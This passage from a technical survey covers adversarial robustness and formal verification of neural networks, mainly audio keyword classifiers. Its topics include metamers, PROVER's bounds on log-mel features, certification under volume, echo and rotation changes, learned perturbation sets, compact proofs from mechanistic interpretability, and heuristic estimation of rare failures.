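They did this for two networks trained to recognise spoken words, each with a fixed first stage modelled on the ear. Twenty listeners heard two-second clips and chose the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. They recognised far fewer words when the match was at a late layer, and the clips from those layers sounded like noise. Image networks, including some trained without labels, gave similar results.

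Other networks also failed to recognise many of these inputs, mostly the same ones that people found hard. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from the individual network rather than from a general difference between machines and people. Training on attacked inputs made the metamers easier to recognise. For sound, this worked better when the attacks altered the output of the ear-like stage instead of the waveform. Even then, many metamers from late layers remained unrecognisable.

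*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) generated metamers, images that produce nearly the same activations as an original image, for several networks at once. Metamers from the late layers of single networks were unrecognisable, but those that matched four convolutional networks were recognisable. Groups of ordinary transformers did not show this improvement. The study measured recognisability by whether other classifiers gave the right label and did not test people directly.

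Results for audio models also suggest that features depend on the training task. *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?* (2026) reports that deeper layers of one sound-generating model more closely matched human judgements of how alike two speakers sound. The paper suggests that models trained to label events such as laughter or singing may lose this information in their later layers. Good performance also doesn't require human-like hearing. In *Hearing Like Humans?* (2026), a leading speech model could match made-up words to rounded or jagged shapes as people do, although its judgements of the sounds themselves agreed only weakly with human judgements.

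A metamer sounds different to people but gets the same label, so it is not a failure of robustness, as an adversarial example is when it sounds the same but gets a different label. A network that ignored its input and always answered "left" would be perfectly robust, yet every sound would be a metamer of every other. Among image networks trained on attacks, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between robustness and how recognisable the metamers were. Metamers do show that distance in a late layer is a poor measure of similarity in sound, because a feature ball of almost zero radius can contain the activations of both a spoken word and a burst of noise.

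### Artefacts or real regularities?

The philosopher Cameron Buckner has suggested that some non-robust features may be artefacts, which are systematic patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the Doppler effect makes the pitch of a train's horn seem to fall as the train passes. A listener who doesn't know about the effect would wrongly conclude that the horn itself had changed, but anyone who understands it can use the shift to calculate the train's speed.

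Another of his examples, from signal processing, is the overshoot that appears at the edge of a sudden jump in a signal when a finite number of pure tones approximates it. Adding more tones makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but gives the wrong height there, so whether it is useful or misleading depends on what one wants to know. On this view, non-robust features can carry information, but people should be cautious about relying on them until they understand their origin.

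Ilyas and colleagues regard non-robust features as real regularities in the data that people don't perceive. A classifier treats a tail or a pair of ears like any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. Buckner also takes this possibility seriously. Some animals have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in a bird's feathers that are real even though most people can't see them.

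He proposes looking for the same feature with many different methods, since a pattern that keeps appearing is less likely to be an artefact of one of them. The evidence so far is mixed. Non-robust features work across architectures and on unaltered photographs, which supports the view that they are real regularities in the data. But they are much less useful under other training methods, which suggests that they depend partly on how a network is trained. Bugs that fool only one network are not regularities of the data in any useful sense.

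The two views give different reasons for wanting robustness. If a feature is an artefact of processing, a new microphone or compression format might break its link to the label, so a network that relied on it less might work better in new conditions. But removing a feature that is a real regularity discards evidence. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, training on attacks lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%. Robustness may still be worth the lower accuracy, because people want the label to depend on what they can hear or see. The ordinary loss doesn't include this requirement, so they have to impose it through the perturbation set.

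### Which activations can an input produce?

Neither view determines whether a proof is possible. That depends on which activations the proof considers. Take a hidden layer with two units,

h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1,

and let the lead of "left" over "right" be y = 1.5 − h₁ − h₂. For any x, at least one of the units is zero and the other is at most 1, so y is never below 0.5 and the label is robust.

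No x can set both hidden units to 1, because x can't be positive and negative at once. But someone who perturbs the hidden layer freely, letting each unit take any value from 0 to 1, might set both to 1 and get y = −0.5, which looks like a counterexample.

Interval propagation would fail here for the same reason. Linear relaxation succeeds because its upper bounds, (x + 1)/2 for h₁ and (1 − x)/2 for h₂, add up to 1, so y ≥ 0.5. These bounds still allow both units to be 0.5, which no input produces. The extra activations don't invalidate the proof. As with a feature ball, a proof is sound if its set includes everything an allowed input can produce.

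Leaving out reachable activations is the dangerous mistake. With 0.9 in place of 1.5, both units are zero at x = 0, and y stays at or above 0.1 as long as neither unit rises above 0.4. The label is therefore constant in that feature ball. But x = 1 gives h₁ = 1, which is outside the ball, and y = −0.1, so the constant label inside the ball doesn't establish robustness for x between −1 and 1.

A verifier also cannot consider only the activations seen on ordinary recordings. Stevinson and colleagues note that attackers can activate features in combinations that natural data never produce. Some allowed input still produces these combinations, so a proof has to cover them. A verifier that propagates the perturbation set through each layer covers them automatically, even if no one can interpret the features.

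After training, a learned feature is a fixed formula, just like an engineered one. A verifier with access to the weights can bound its output in the same way, as α,β-CROWN did for the learned filters of VGG-16.

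## Can real-world changes be described precisely enough to prove something about them?

A verifier that can propagate a set of inputs through learned filters can also propagate a set through the log-mel formula that comes before them. The perturbation set can then consist of waveforms, which avoids the mismatch between balls in feature space and actual sounds. The change must be described exactly, however. This is possible for faint noise, volume changes and echoes, but nobody can write a formula for a different speaker or a worn machine.

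### Faint noise on the waveform

Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, did this for spoken words. Their verifier, PROVER, lets every sample of a recording move up or down by at most a fixed amount. They measure the amount in decibels relative to the loudest sample:

20 · log₁₀(largest change / largest sample).

At −80 dB, the largest change is one ten-thousandth of the recording's peak. If the recording peaks at the top of the 16-bit scale, −90 dB is about one step on that scale, −80 dB is about three, and −70 dB is about ten. If a word reaches 70 decibels in the room at its loudest, noise at −70 dB is near the threshold of hearing.

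PROVER groups the log-mel calculation into four stages. The first uses one matrix for every step through the Fourier transform, including pre-emphasis, which subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample. The second squares the real and imaginary parts of each frequency component. The third uses another matrix to add the squares into band energies, and the fourth takes the logarithm.

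Both matrices preserve linear bounds exactly, so only the square and the logarithm need approximations. Suppose one part of a tone, y, lies between 1 and 4. Then y² lies below the chord 5y − 4 and above the parallel tangent 5y − 6.25. But at y = 1 this tangent equals −1.25, and a negative energy has no logarithm. PROVER therefore uses a different tangent, close to 4y − 4, whose lowest value, at y = 1, is just above zero. For the logarithm, the chord lies below the curve and the tangent at the midpoint lies above it.

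These lines keep the connection between the features and the original samples. On spoken digits, the basic version of PROVER certified 86% of recordings at −90 dB and 70% at −80 dB. When Ryou and colleagues instead used plain intervals for the square and the logarithm, the shares fell to 61% and 20%.

### The recurrent network

The features then enter an LSTM, a network that processes the frames one at a time and carries a memory from each frame to the next. At every step it multiplies pairs of quantities, at least one of which is the output of an S-shaped function. Each product forms a curved surface over two variables, which the verifier must bound with one plane below and one above.

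To find the lower plane, PROVER picks 100 random points on the surface and uses linear programming to fit the closest plane that stays below all of them. The surface may still dip below the plane between those points. PROVER therefore calculates exactly how far the surface dips below the plane at its furthest point and lowers the plane by that amount, which makes it a sound lower bound.

Choosing the tightest plane for each surface can weaken the proof as a whole. The full version of PROVER therefore fits five candidate planes and adjusts their mixture to raise the lower bound on the correct label's final lead. A positive bound proves robustness. In a small example from the paper, the tightest planes give a bound of −0.11, and the adjusted mixture raises it to 0.01.

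The digit classifier has two LSTM layers of 32 units each, uses ten mel bands and is 83.6% accurate. At −70 dB, the full version certified twice as many recordings as the basic one. A second classifier, for 35 spoken words, has two layers of 50 units each and is 80% accurate. Of the recordings this classifier got right, the full version certified 75% at −110 dB and 46% at −100 dB. Even for a recording that peaks at full scale, a −100 dB change is only a third of a 16-bit step, so a 16-bit file can't store it.

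Randomized smoothing gives guarantees of a similar size for a convolutional network. At their highest noise level, Park and colleagues report a median certified radius about 66 dB below the recording, so the guarantee covers changes with up to about 1/2,000 of the recording's Euclidean length. If the recording's peak is ten times its typical sample, this allows every sample to change by about −86 dB on PROVER's scale. The median equals the largest radius that 10,000 noisy copies can certify, so at least half of the true radii may be larger.

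These guarantees apply to real waveforms, unlike those Pal and Johnson reported for spectral features, but they cover only faint noise. A larger ball could include everyday changes, though describing each of those changes separately is usually better.

### Volume

Changing the volume multiplies every sample by a constant c. Some systems first scale each recording to a fixed average loudness. As Park and colleagues note, c then cancels out, so the label is the same at every volume and no verifier is needed.

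Without that scaling, a volume change still adds the same number to every log-mel value, except near silence. A verifier can therefore put an extra layer in front of the network that adds a single input t to all 6,272 features. Volumes from half to double the original correspond to t between −1.39 and 1.39. If the verifier divides this range into 100 equal slices, no feature moves more than 0.014 within a slice from its value at the slice's centre.

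Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*, instead classify copies of the input at random volumes and take a majority vote. Volume changes add up in decibels, so raising the volume by 2 dB and then by 3 dB is the same as raising it by 5 dB. The smoothing theorem therefore applies to the number of decibels, and the certified radius is a range of volumes.

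They tested a classifier of 30 spoken commands on 100 recordings, and it labelled 93 correctly without smoothing. The smoothed version was correct and certified on 92 for volume changes of up to 1 dB, 89 for 2 dB, 83 for 3 dB and 69 for 4 dB. The paper converts these limits to ±1.12, ±1.26, ±1.41 and ±1.58 dB, but those numbers are amplitude multipliers, not decibels. Srivastava and colleagues note that the level of a sound falls by 6 dB each time the distance from a small source doubles. A drop of 3 dB is therefore like stepping back from 1 metre to 1.4 metres.

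Even a volume change isn't quite exact, because the computer rounds the samples afterward. Two changes in a row therefore give a slightly different recording from one combined change. Fischer and colleagues allow for this by bounding the length of the rounding error and requiring the classifier to tolerate any noise of that length. Their bound of 0.005 held for only about 75% of recordings. They also estimated it only for changes of up to 3 dB, so it doesn't support their result for 4 dB.

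In another of the paper's experiments, the method received a recording whose volume had already been changed and had to bound the rounding error without seeing the original. It found a bound of at most 0.0055 for 92 of 100 recordings. That figure counts recordings with such a bound, not certified recordings, and the paper does not report how many of the 92 were certified. In the other eight, many samples had exceeded the 16-bit range and been cut off at ±1 (clipping), so many different originals could have produced the same recording.

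A verifier with the weights could include clipping in its description, because two ReLUs reproduce it exactly:

clip(v) = −1 + ReLU(v + 1) − ReLU(v − 1).

But someone has to know that the microphone clips, and at what level. The order of operations also matters. When Park and colleagues clipped recordings after adding smoothing noise, the share of keywords that were both correctly labeled and certified fell from 92% to 80%. Their recordings had been scaled to a fixed average loudness, so clipping removed much more than the noise had added.

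### Echoes

With a single reflection from a wall, the recording becomes

y[n] = x[n] + a · x[n − d],

where d is the delay in samples and a is the strength of the echo. If the reflected path is 17 metres longer than the direct one, the echo arrives about 50 milliseconds late, which is 800 samples.

Take a tiny recording, (1, 0.5, −0.25, 0), and an echo one sample later. The result is

(1, 0.5 + a, −0.25 + 0.5a, −0.25a).

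As a rises from 0 to 0.4, the second sample rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and the third from −0.25 to −0.05. Every sample depends linearly on a, so an added layer with a as its only input describes all these echoes exactly. Giving each sample its own range would also allow a second sample of 0.9 with a third of −0.25, which no echo of this recording produces.

The echo's effect on the features can also be described precisely. A delay of 800 samples is exactly five frame steps, so if F(t) is a tone's Fourier value in frame t, the echo changes it to F(t) + a · F(t − 5). Bounds like PROVER's can then handle the square and the logarithm. Just after a word ends, F(t) is close to zero, so only the echo remains. With a = 0.1, the log energies there are 4.6 below those of the word itself, but without the echo they could be more than 20 below. Even a weak echo can therefore shift some features by more than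 15, far outside any useful feature ball.

A real room produces thousands of reflections. Its impulse response h lists the strength of the sound arriving at each delay, and the recording becomes

y[n] = h₀ · x[n] + h₁ · x[n − 1] + h₂ · x[n − 2] + …

This operation is a convolution. For a given recording, it is linear in h, so a linear layer can still represent it. But a half-second response contains 8,000 numbers, and most lists of that length don't describe any room. Even the average of two measured responses may not belong to a real room. The formula for a room's effect is exact, but finding out which responses occur requires measurements.

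Blurring an image is also a convolution. In *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, Brückner and Lomuscio put a linear layer in front of the network to apply camera shake, blur or sharpening, and use a few numbers to control its strength. The same method should work for echoes.

Real recordings usually contain several changes at once, and proving robustness to each change separately doesn't prove robustness to all of them together. Suppose the score for "left" leads by 1.0, the worst allowed echo reduces that lead by 0.6, and the worst allowed noise also reduces it by 0.6. The label stays the same under either change alone, but together they could reduce the lead to −0.2, which would change the label. *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) verifies robustness to convolutions and independent pixel noise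 together for images.

### Rotation and camera movement

Rotating an image also follows a formula, but the rotated points fall between the original pixels, so software has to interpolate. Rotating a picture by 10 degrees and then by 20 therefore gives a slightly different picture from rotating it by 30.

Fischer and colleagues tested the effect of ignoring this difference. For 30 small colour images, they calculated the range of angles that the smoothing formula would certify and tried random rotations within it. The label changed for 14 of the images. In a related test, the violations disappeared when they used a single combined rotation.

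Their certificates therefore include an allowance for the interpolation error, as with volume. With this allowance, 85% of handwritten digits were classified correctly and certified for rotations of up to 30 degrees, as were 50% of larger photographs in ten classes. Calculating the worst error over all angles took too long for the photographs, so they used the largest error among ten random angles. They acknowledge that this formally limits the guarantee to random rotations.

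*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) derives an exact formula for how each pixel changes as the camera moves in three dimensions, then computes linear bounds for a verifier. The method needs a mostly flat scene, such as road markings or a runway. In a scene with depth, moving the camera reveals surfaces that the original photograph doesn't show, so a formula based on that photograph alone can't be complete.

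Sometimes a formula for a real-world change exists, but the verifier can't process it. *veriFIRE* (2026) studied a wildfire detector whose sensor manufacturer supplied a formula for how the sensor blurs a target. The researchers trained a small network to approximate the formula, using four inputs (two for position, one for the spread of the blur and one for the target's intensity), and verified this network together with the detector. The proof covers only the blur that the small network produces. Extending it to the manufacturer's formula would require a bound on the difference between the network's output and the formula's for every allowed setting. The formula would still have to match the sensor for the proof to apply to real images.

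### Changes without a formula

The effect of rain on a microphone can be partly described. Srivastava and colleagues point out that water in the windscreen weakens high frequencies, which a filter can imitate, and a filter is another convolution. The patter of drops on the housing is harder to describe. Engineers have recordings of other people's voices and of worn bearings, but no formula for either.

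Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, train a generative model on pairs of examples, each consisting of an original and a changed version. The model g takes an original x and a short list of numbers z, called a latent code, and produces a changed version. The perturbation set is

S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

Different codes might produce fog, blur or both. For sound, one could play the same recordings in dry weather and in rain, or record a machine before and after it wears out. Pairing recordings of two speakers is harder because they don't pronounce a word with the same timing.

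The generator is a network, so a verifier can place it in front of the classifier and check every code in the ball. A benchmark in *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) does this with a generator that slants handwritten digits. A successful proof shows that the classifier gives the right label to everything the generator can produce from a given digit and the allowed codes. It does not show that the generator can produce every slanted digit that people write.

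### How well does a learned set cover reality?

Wong and Kolter give a partial answer. They prove that if the generator's training loss is low enough on a pair of original and changed images, some allowed code produces an image close to the real changed version. They warn that real models may not reach the theoretical limit at which the error vanishes. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relies on their result to justify verifying classifiers against learned sets.

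A real image can be close to the set without being in it. On CIFAR-10 images with 12 kinds of corruption, including fog and blur, the average error between generated and real images was 0.005. If this is a mean squared error on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical pixel value is off by about 0.07, or 18 steps out of 255, and the generated image is a Euclidean distance of about 3.9 from the real one. One could cover the real image by also certifying a ball of that radius around every generated image, but 3.9 is more than nine times the radius of 0.42 in LipNeXt's CIFAR-10 results.

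The choice of ε also excludes some real corruptions. Wong and Kolter tested three values, which correspond to the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of the codes for corrupted images. At the middle value, half of the corrupted images have codes outside the ball. Training on the worst images in this set still raised accuracy under attacks within the middle ball to 66%, compared with 18% for an ordinary network, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.2% to 94.6%. The accuracies under attack are measurements and do not prove robustness.

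The theorem also covers only pairs with a low loss. Test pairs can show whether the generator works on new images with familiar kinds of fog, but not whether it can produce a kind of fog that nobody photographed. Expanding the set of allowed changes to be safe can make a proof impossible, because a generator flexible enough to imitate every speaker's "left" might also produce something that sounds like "lift", and the classifier should then change its answer.

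### Sampling changes to a voice

*Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* samples changes to sound instead of proving anything about all of them. It tested a fake-voice detector on 300 recordings, with up to 20,000 random versions of each. The table shows the share of recordings for which the method puts the chance of a wrong answer below one in 100,000.

| Change | Share of recordings |
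|---|---|
| Volume, −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% |
| Removing frequencies above a limit of 2.5 to 3 kHz | 97.7% |
| Volume, −10 to +20 dB | 88.0% |
| Pitch, up to six semitones either way | 58.7% |
| Background noise, 15 to 30 dB below the speech | 34.7% |
| Room responses from a public collection | 8.0% |

The low figure for rooms may be partly due to the method, which could not estimate the risk with the required confidence for many recordings. The paper acknowledges that it can be hard to tell whether a low figure comes from a cautious estimate or a fragile detector.

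The high figures also depend on the assumption that the samples show how much the detector's scores vary. If one volume setting in 100,000 fooled the detector, 20,000 random tests would miss every such setting 82% of the time. The method reaches a stronger conclusion by also using the detector's scores, but it estimates their variability from the same samples, so the estimate might not reflect a rare failure that the samples missed.

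The same approach works for speech generators, which have no simple formula. For a text-to-speech system called F5, the method gave an upper limit of 40% on the share of generated clips that pass as genuine. Training the detector on some of F5's output lowered the limit to 23%. Both limits apply only to that version of F5 and the texts in the test, since a new version could produce different speech.

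### Checking the description against recordings

The ISO standard requires clearly defined limits for the domain of a proof, but such limits can still exclude changes that occur in practice. Suppose a company proves that its keyword recogniser handles any one echo with a strength of up to 0.4 and a delay of up to 50 milliseconds, plus noise of up to −80 dB. It could check whether this set covers real rooms by playing known sounds in them and recording the results. For each recording, engineers would find the echo that fits best, subtract it and measure what remains. In most rooms, the other reflections would leave far more than −80 dB, so the proof would not cover the recording.

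The company could then describe more reflections, prove robustness again and test the new set on fresh recordings. If 299 random recordings from its customers' rooms all fall inside the set, the company can be 95% confident that at least 99% of such recordings do. This estimate applies only to similar rooms and microphones.

For ordinary use, the company could get the same statistical guarantee more simply by checking the label on each of the 299 recordings. But the proof also covers the worst case within the set, so someone who chooses the echo and the noise within the described limits can't change the answer.

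## Does understanding a network's internal workings make proofs easier?

A verifier needs a network's weights but not an explanation of what they compute. α,β-CROWN, for example, proved robustness for VGG-16 without one. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out from the weights which algorithm a network has learned, and knowing the algorithm might make proofs shorter.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit that reads 100 bits, only the first ten of which affect its output. Anyone who knows this can find the circuit's average output exactly by running it on 1,024 inputs instead of 2^100. For the result to count as a proof, though, they must also prove that the other 90 bits make no difference.

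### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on small transformers. Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should return the largest. It has one attention layer, which takes a weighted average of information about the four numbers. The researchers trained 151 such networks, which on average were right on 99.92% of inputs.

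There are 64^4 possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. This brute-force proof treats the network as a black box and takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

The network's weights reveal a simple mechanism. The attention layer gives more attention weight to larger numbers, and each increase of 1 multiplies that weight by about 3.4. The layer then copies the most heavily weighted number to the output. For the input (12, 5, 40, 9), almost all the attention weight goes to 40. If the two largest numbers are 40 and 39, they get about 77% and 23% of it.

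The first shortcut relies on the averaging. Roughly, two different smaller numbers can't push the network closer to a wrong answer than copies of the worse one would. So if the network is right on (12, 12, 40, 9), (5, 5, 40, 9) and a few similar inputs, it must also be right on (12, 5, 40, 9). This leaves a few hundred thousand cases to check. The proof also multiplies the network's matrices together once and reuses the results, so it takes only 34 million operations. It guarantees an average accuracy of 95.3%.

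The second shortcut uses more of the mechanism. Numbers far below the largest get almost no weight, so the proof groups them and assumes the worst case for them each time. This takes about 2 million operations but guarantees only 70.2%.

Even that figure depends on knowing which quantities vary together. Suppose we want a lower bound on y + (z − y), with y between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 0.1, but can only minimize one part at a time. The minimums of the two parts are 0 and −10, so the bound is −10, although the sum is never negative. Someone who knows that the second part depends mainly on y can move its average over z, 0.05 − y, into the first part. The parts become 0.05 and z − 0.05, whose minimums add up to 0, the true minimum of the sum. Without this correction, the second shortcut guarantees only 34.9%.

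### Longer inputs

Gross and colleagues also trained networks to find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 numbers. The table shows the average guarantees.

| Numbers per input | Operations, brute force | Operations, first shortcut | Guarantee, first shortcut | Guarantee, second shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10^14 | 34 million | 95.3% | 70.2% |
| 5 | 2 × 10^16 | 67 million | 94.1% | 70.5% |
| 10 | 8 × 10^25 | 270 million | 91.4% | 67.4% |
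| 20 | 4 × 10^44 | 540 million | 88.4% | 56.1% |

For 20 numbers, a brute-force proof would take about 10^21 times as much computation as training GPT-3, while the first shortcut took less than two minutes. This is good evidence that understanding a network's internal workings can make an otherwise infeasible proof practical.

Across 102 proof strategies, shorter proofs generally relied on more understanding of the network and gave weaker guarantees. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be stronger when the simple description matched the network more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore uses compact proofs to grade explanations, since a good explanation should give a strong guarantee from a short proof.

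If only the average accuracy matters, testing the network on random inputs is much easier than proving a bound. By Hoeffding's inequality, 100,000 random inputs give an estimate within half a percentage point with 95% confidence, however long the inputs are. The proofs give certainty, but for inputs of 20 numbers they guarantee only 88.4% accuracy, when the measured accuracy is about 99.5%.

### Small errors that add up

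The guarantees are weak partly because the simple account of the network leaves small remainders in the matrices, and these remainders follow no known pattern. Approximating each matrix separately avoids multiplying them out, but the proof must then allow for the remainders combining in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this on the attention calculation, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless.

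For example, 100 errors of 0.01 add up to 1 if they all have the same sign. With random signs, the total is typically about 0.1. A proof has to allow for a total of 1 unless someone can show why the errors partly cancel. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for the cancellation, in which case better interpretability would not help.

### Average accuracy and robustness

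Gross and colleagues prove theorems about average accuracy over a finite set of inputs, though they present compact proofs as a step towards certifying "global robustness". A guarantee of 95.3% accuracy allows errors on up to about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs. A network could satisfy it and still be right on (12, 5, 40, 9) but wrong on (13, 5, 40, 9).

The first shortcut contains something close to a robustness proof, because it establishes the right answer for individual inputs. One could use it to check that the answer stays 40 whenever the 12 changes to another number below 40. But it goes through combinations of 64 possible values, and a waveform has no comparably short list of cases.

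### Modular addition and automatic proofs

In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to networks with a layer of 512 ReLUs. The networks add two numbers modulo 59, so 50 + 20 gives 11. Researchers already knew what the ReLU layer computed, but only from running it on every input.

Yip and colleagues found that each ReLU in effect computes the area of a thin rectangle, and that the rectangles together approximate the area under a curve. If the inputs are a and b and the candidate answer is c, the exact area is

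(2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c)),

where k is a multiple of 2π/59. This is largest when c is the correct sum. The main part of the curve never has a slope above 2, so its height at any point differs from the rectangle's by at most twice the distance to the point where the ReLU samples it. Adding up these differences bounds the error for all 3,481 pairs of inputs without running the network on any of them.

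For the four values of k that one network used, the proven limit on this layer's error was 48% to 70% of the typical size of the correct result, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. The limit is informative because it is below 100%, but it doesn't show how often the network gives the right sum.

People had to devise these proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to generate them automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that describes several layers with a single list of features. If the description is off by e after one layer and the next layer has Lipschitz constant K, the error after that next layer is at most K·e plus any new error. With K = 2 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bounds after the first four layers are 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.5.

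On a small model that writes stories, the method gave informative bounds within single layers, but not for the whole model. Some of the new error arises when several features affect the same ReLU. Adding a penalty during the crosscoder's training raised the strongest feature's average share of a ReLU's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activations almost as well.

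*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes work by Hadad and colleagues that comes closer to proving robustness. They use a verifier to find a small part of a network, called a circuit, that provably agrees with the whole network throughout a continuous region of inputs. Suppose the circuit's highest score leads the others by at least 0.5 everywhere in the region, and each of its scores is within 0.2 of the network's. Then the same score leads by at least 0.1 in the network, so the network's label is robust there.

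Proving that the circuit agrees with the full network requires analysing both. The circuit may make the result easier to understand without making it easier to prove. The method currently works only on small models.

### Do readable features stay the same?

Larger models rarely have a mechanism that people can describe as simply as "find the largest number and copy it". Researchers often use sparse autoencoders instead, which rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature gets a label based on the inputs that activate it. If the labels are meant to explain a model's behaviour, they shouldn't change much when someone rewords a sentence.

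*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (Li, Srinivas and colleagues, 2025) tested sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 and Llama 3 language models. Replacing one word with a synonym changed roughly 30% of the most active features. It didn't switch any of the individually selected features on or off, but these were the strongest and weakest features, which are probably the hardest to switch.

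Deliberate attacks did much more damage. By replacing or adding a single token (a word or part of a word), an attacker could leave only 20% to 30% of the original features among the most active, and could switch off about 90% of the features they targeted. Some of these changes may be appropriate, since a new word can change a sentence's meaning. But a simple classifier using the model's own activations still usually classified prompts correctly, for example as harmful or harmless, and its rate of missed cases rose by at most 4.5 percentage points. This suggests that much of the instability comes from the autoencoder.

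Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared each sentence's 20 most active features before and after rewording and found large differences between models. After one synonym swap, an average layer of GPT-2 kept about 11 of the 20, while Gemma 2 kept 17 or 18. After a full paraphrase, GPT-2 kept 4 or 5 and Gemma 2 kept 14. GPT-2 itself is also fragile, since a single synonym changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time.

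They then used a verifier to bound the difference between GPT-2's activations and the autoencoder's reconstruction of them. Retraining the autoencoder to reduce this bound lowered it by about 90% at the sixth layer, but only two or three of the top 20 features provably stayed in the top 20. The proof also covers only a set built around the activations of sampled rewordings at that layer. Verifiers can't yet propagate all the allowed rewordings through the whole model without the bounds becoming too loose.

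Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, suggest that one cause of such instability is that active features can nearly cancel each other out. Suppose two features have directions (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). The activation (1, 0) uses only the first feature. Shifting it by 0.1 to (1, 0.1) replaces that feature with the second, which may have a very different label.

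*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* (2020) proves that a sparse description stays sparse under small changes to the input if certain conditions hold. One condition is a positive "encoder gap", which roughly means that no unused feature is close to switching on.

### What a readable feature adds to a proof

Stability makes the labels more trustworthy, but it doesn't provide the bounds that a proof of robustness needs. Suppose an autoencoder for the keyword recogniser finds a feature a for the vowel in "left" and a feature b for the vowel in "right", and the lead of "left" is roughly 2a − b. To prove that the lead stays positive, a verifier needs a lower bound on a and an upper bound on b over every allowed waveform. It gets these by propagating the perturbation set through the earlier layers, which is just as hard whether or not the features have names.

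The verifier must also allow for whatever the autoencoder leaves out. If a is at least 0.8 and b is at most 0.9, then 2a − b is at least 0.7. The proof succeeds if the omitted part can change the lead by at most 0.5, but fails if it can change the lead by 1.

The strongest case for interpretability is therefore that it can reveal structure a general-purpose verifier would miss, such as the weighted average in the network that finds the largest number. Readable features could also help people decide what to prove. But the successful examples are tiny networks with precisely defined tasks, and researchers have used verifiers to prove robustness for much larger networks without understanding their internal workings. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) doubt that we can expect formal proofs of even very simple properties of very small models.

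### Estimates in place of proofs

They propose heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical quantity and an argument about it and returns a best guess, which later arguments can revise. If a relationship is unknown, a proof has to cover the worst case, whereas the estimate is calculated as if there were no relationship. In the earlier example, the estimated sum of the 100 errors would be about 0.1 instead of 1. Gross and colleagues suggest this approach as a possible answer to their problem with unstructured errors.

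People don't have to understand the explanation behind an estimate, because an algorithm would process it. The Alignment Research Center, where much of this work takes place, expects that explanations of real networks could be as large and incomprehensible as the networks themselves.

One use is to estimate the probability of failures too rare to find by testing. Hilton (2025) points out in *Low probability estimation* that such failures can become much more common when conditions change. Suppose a failure occurs only when three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If they are independent, the failure rate is 10^−18. About 3 million samples are enough to roughly estimate the three probabilities, whereas observing the failure directly would take around 10^18. But if the conditions always occur together, the true rate is one in a million, and the estimate is too low by a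 factor of a trillion.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) showed that estimates of this kind can work well for networks with random weights. Their method calculates how the averages, spreads and correlations of the activations change from layer to layer. For example, if the input to a ReLU follows a standard normal distribution, the ReLU's average output can be calculated as 0.399 without running the network.

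On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions had roughly 10 to 100 times lower squared error than sampling with the same amount of computation. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, their typical error was below 30% with about as much computation as 5,695 samples, which would almost always miss such events.

The most detailed version did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. The theoretical guarantees also cover only random weights, and Wu and colleagues expect that trained or maliciously chosen networks will require information about how they were produced. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) found obstacles to building an accurate estimator even for two specific mathematical problems.

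Like random testing, such estimates don't establish robustness. Assuming errors are unrelated may be reasonable for ordinary recordings, but an attacker can search for a recording where the errors all reinforce each other.
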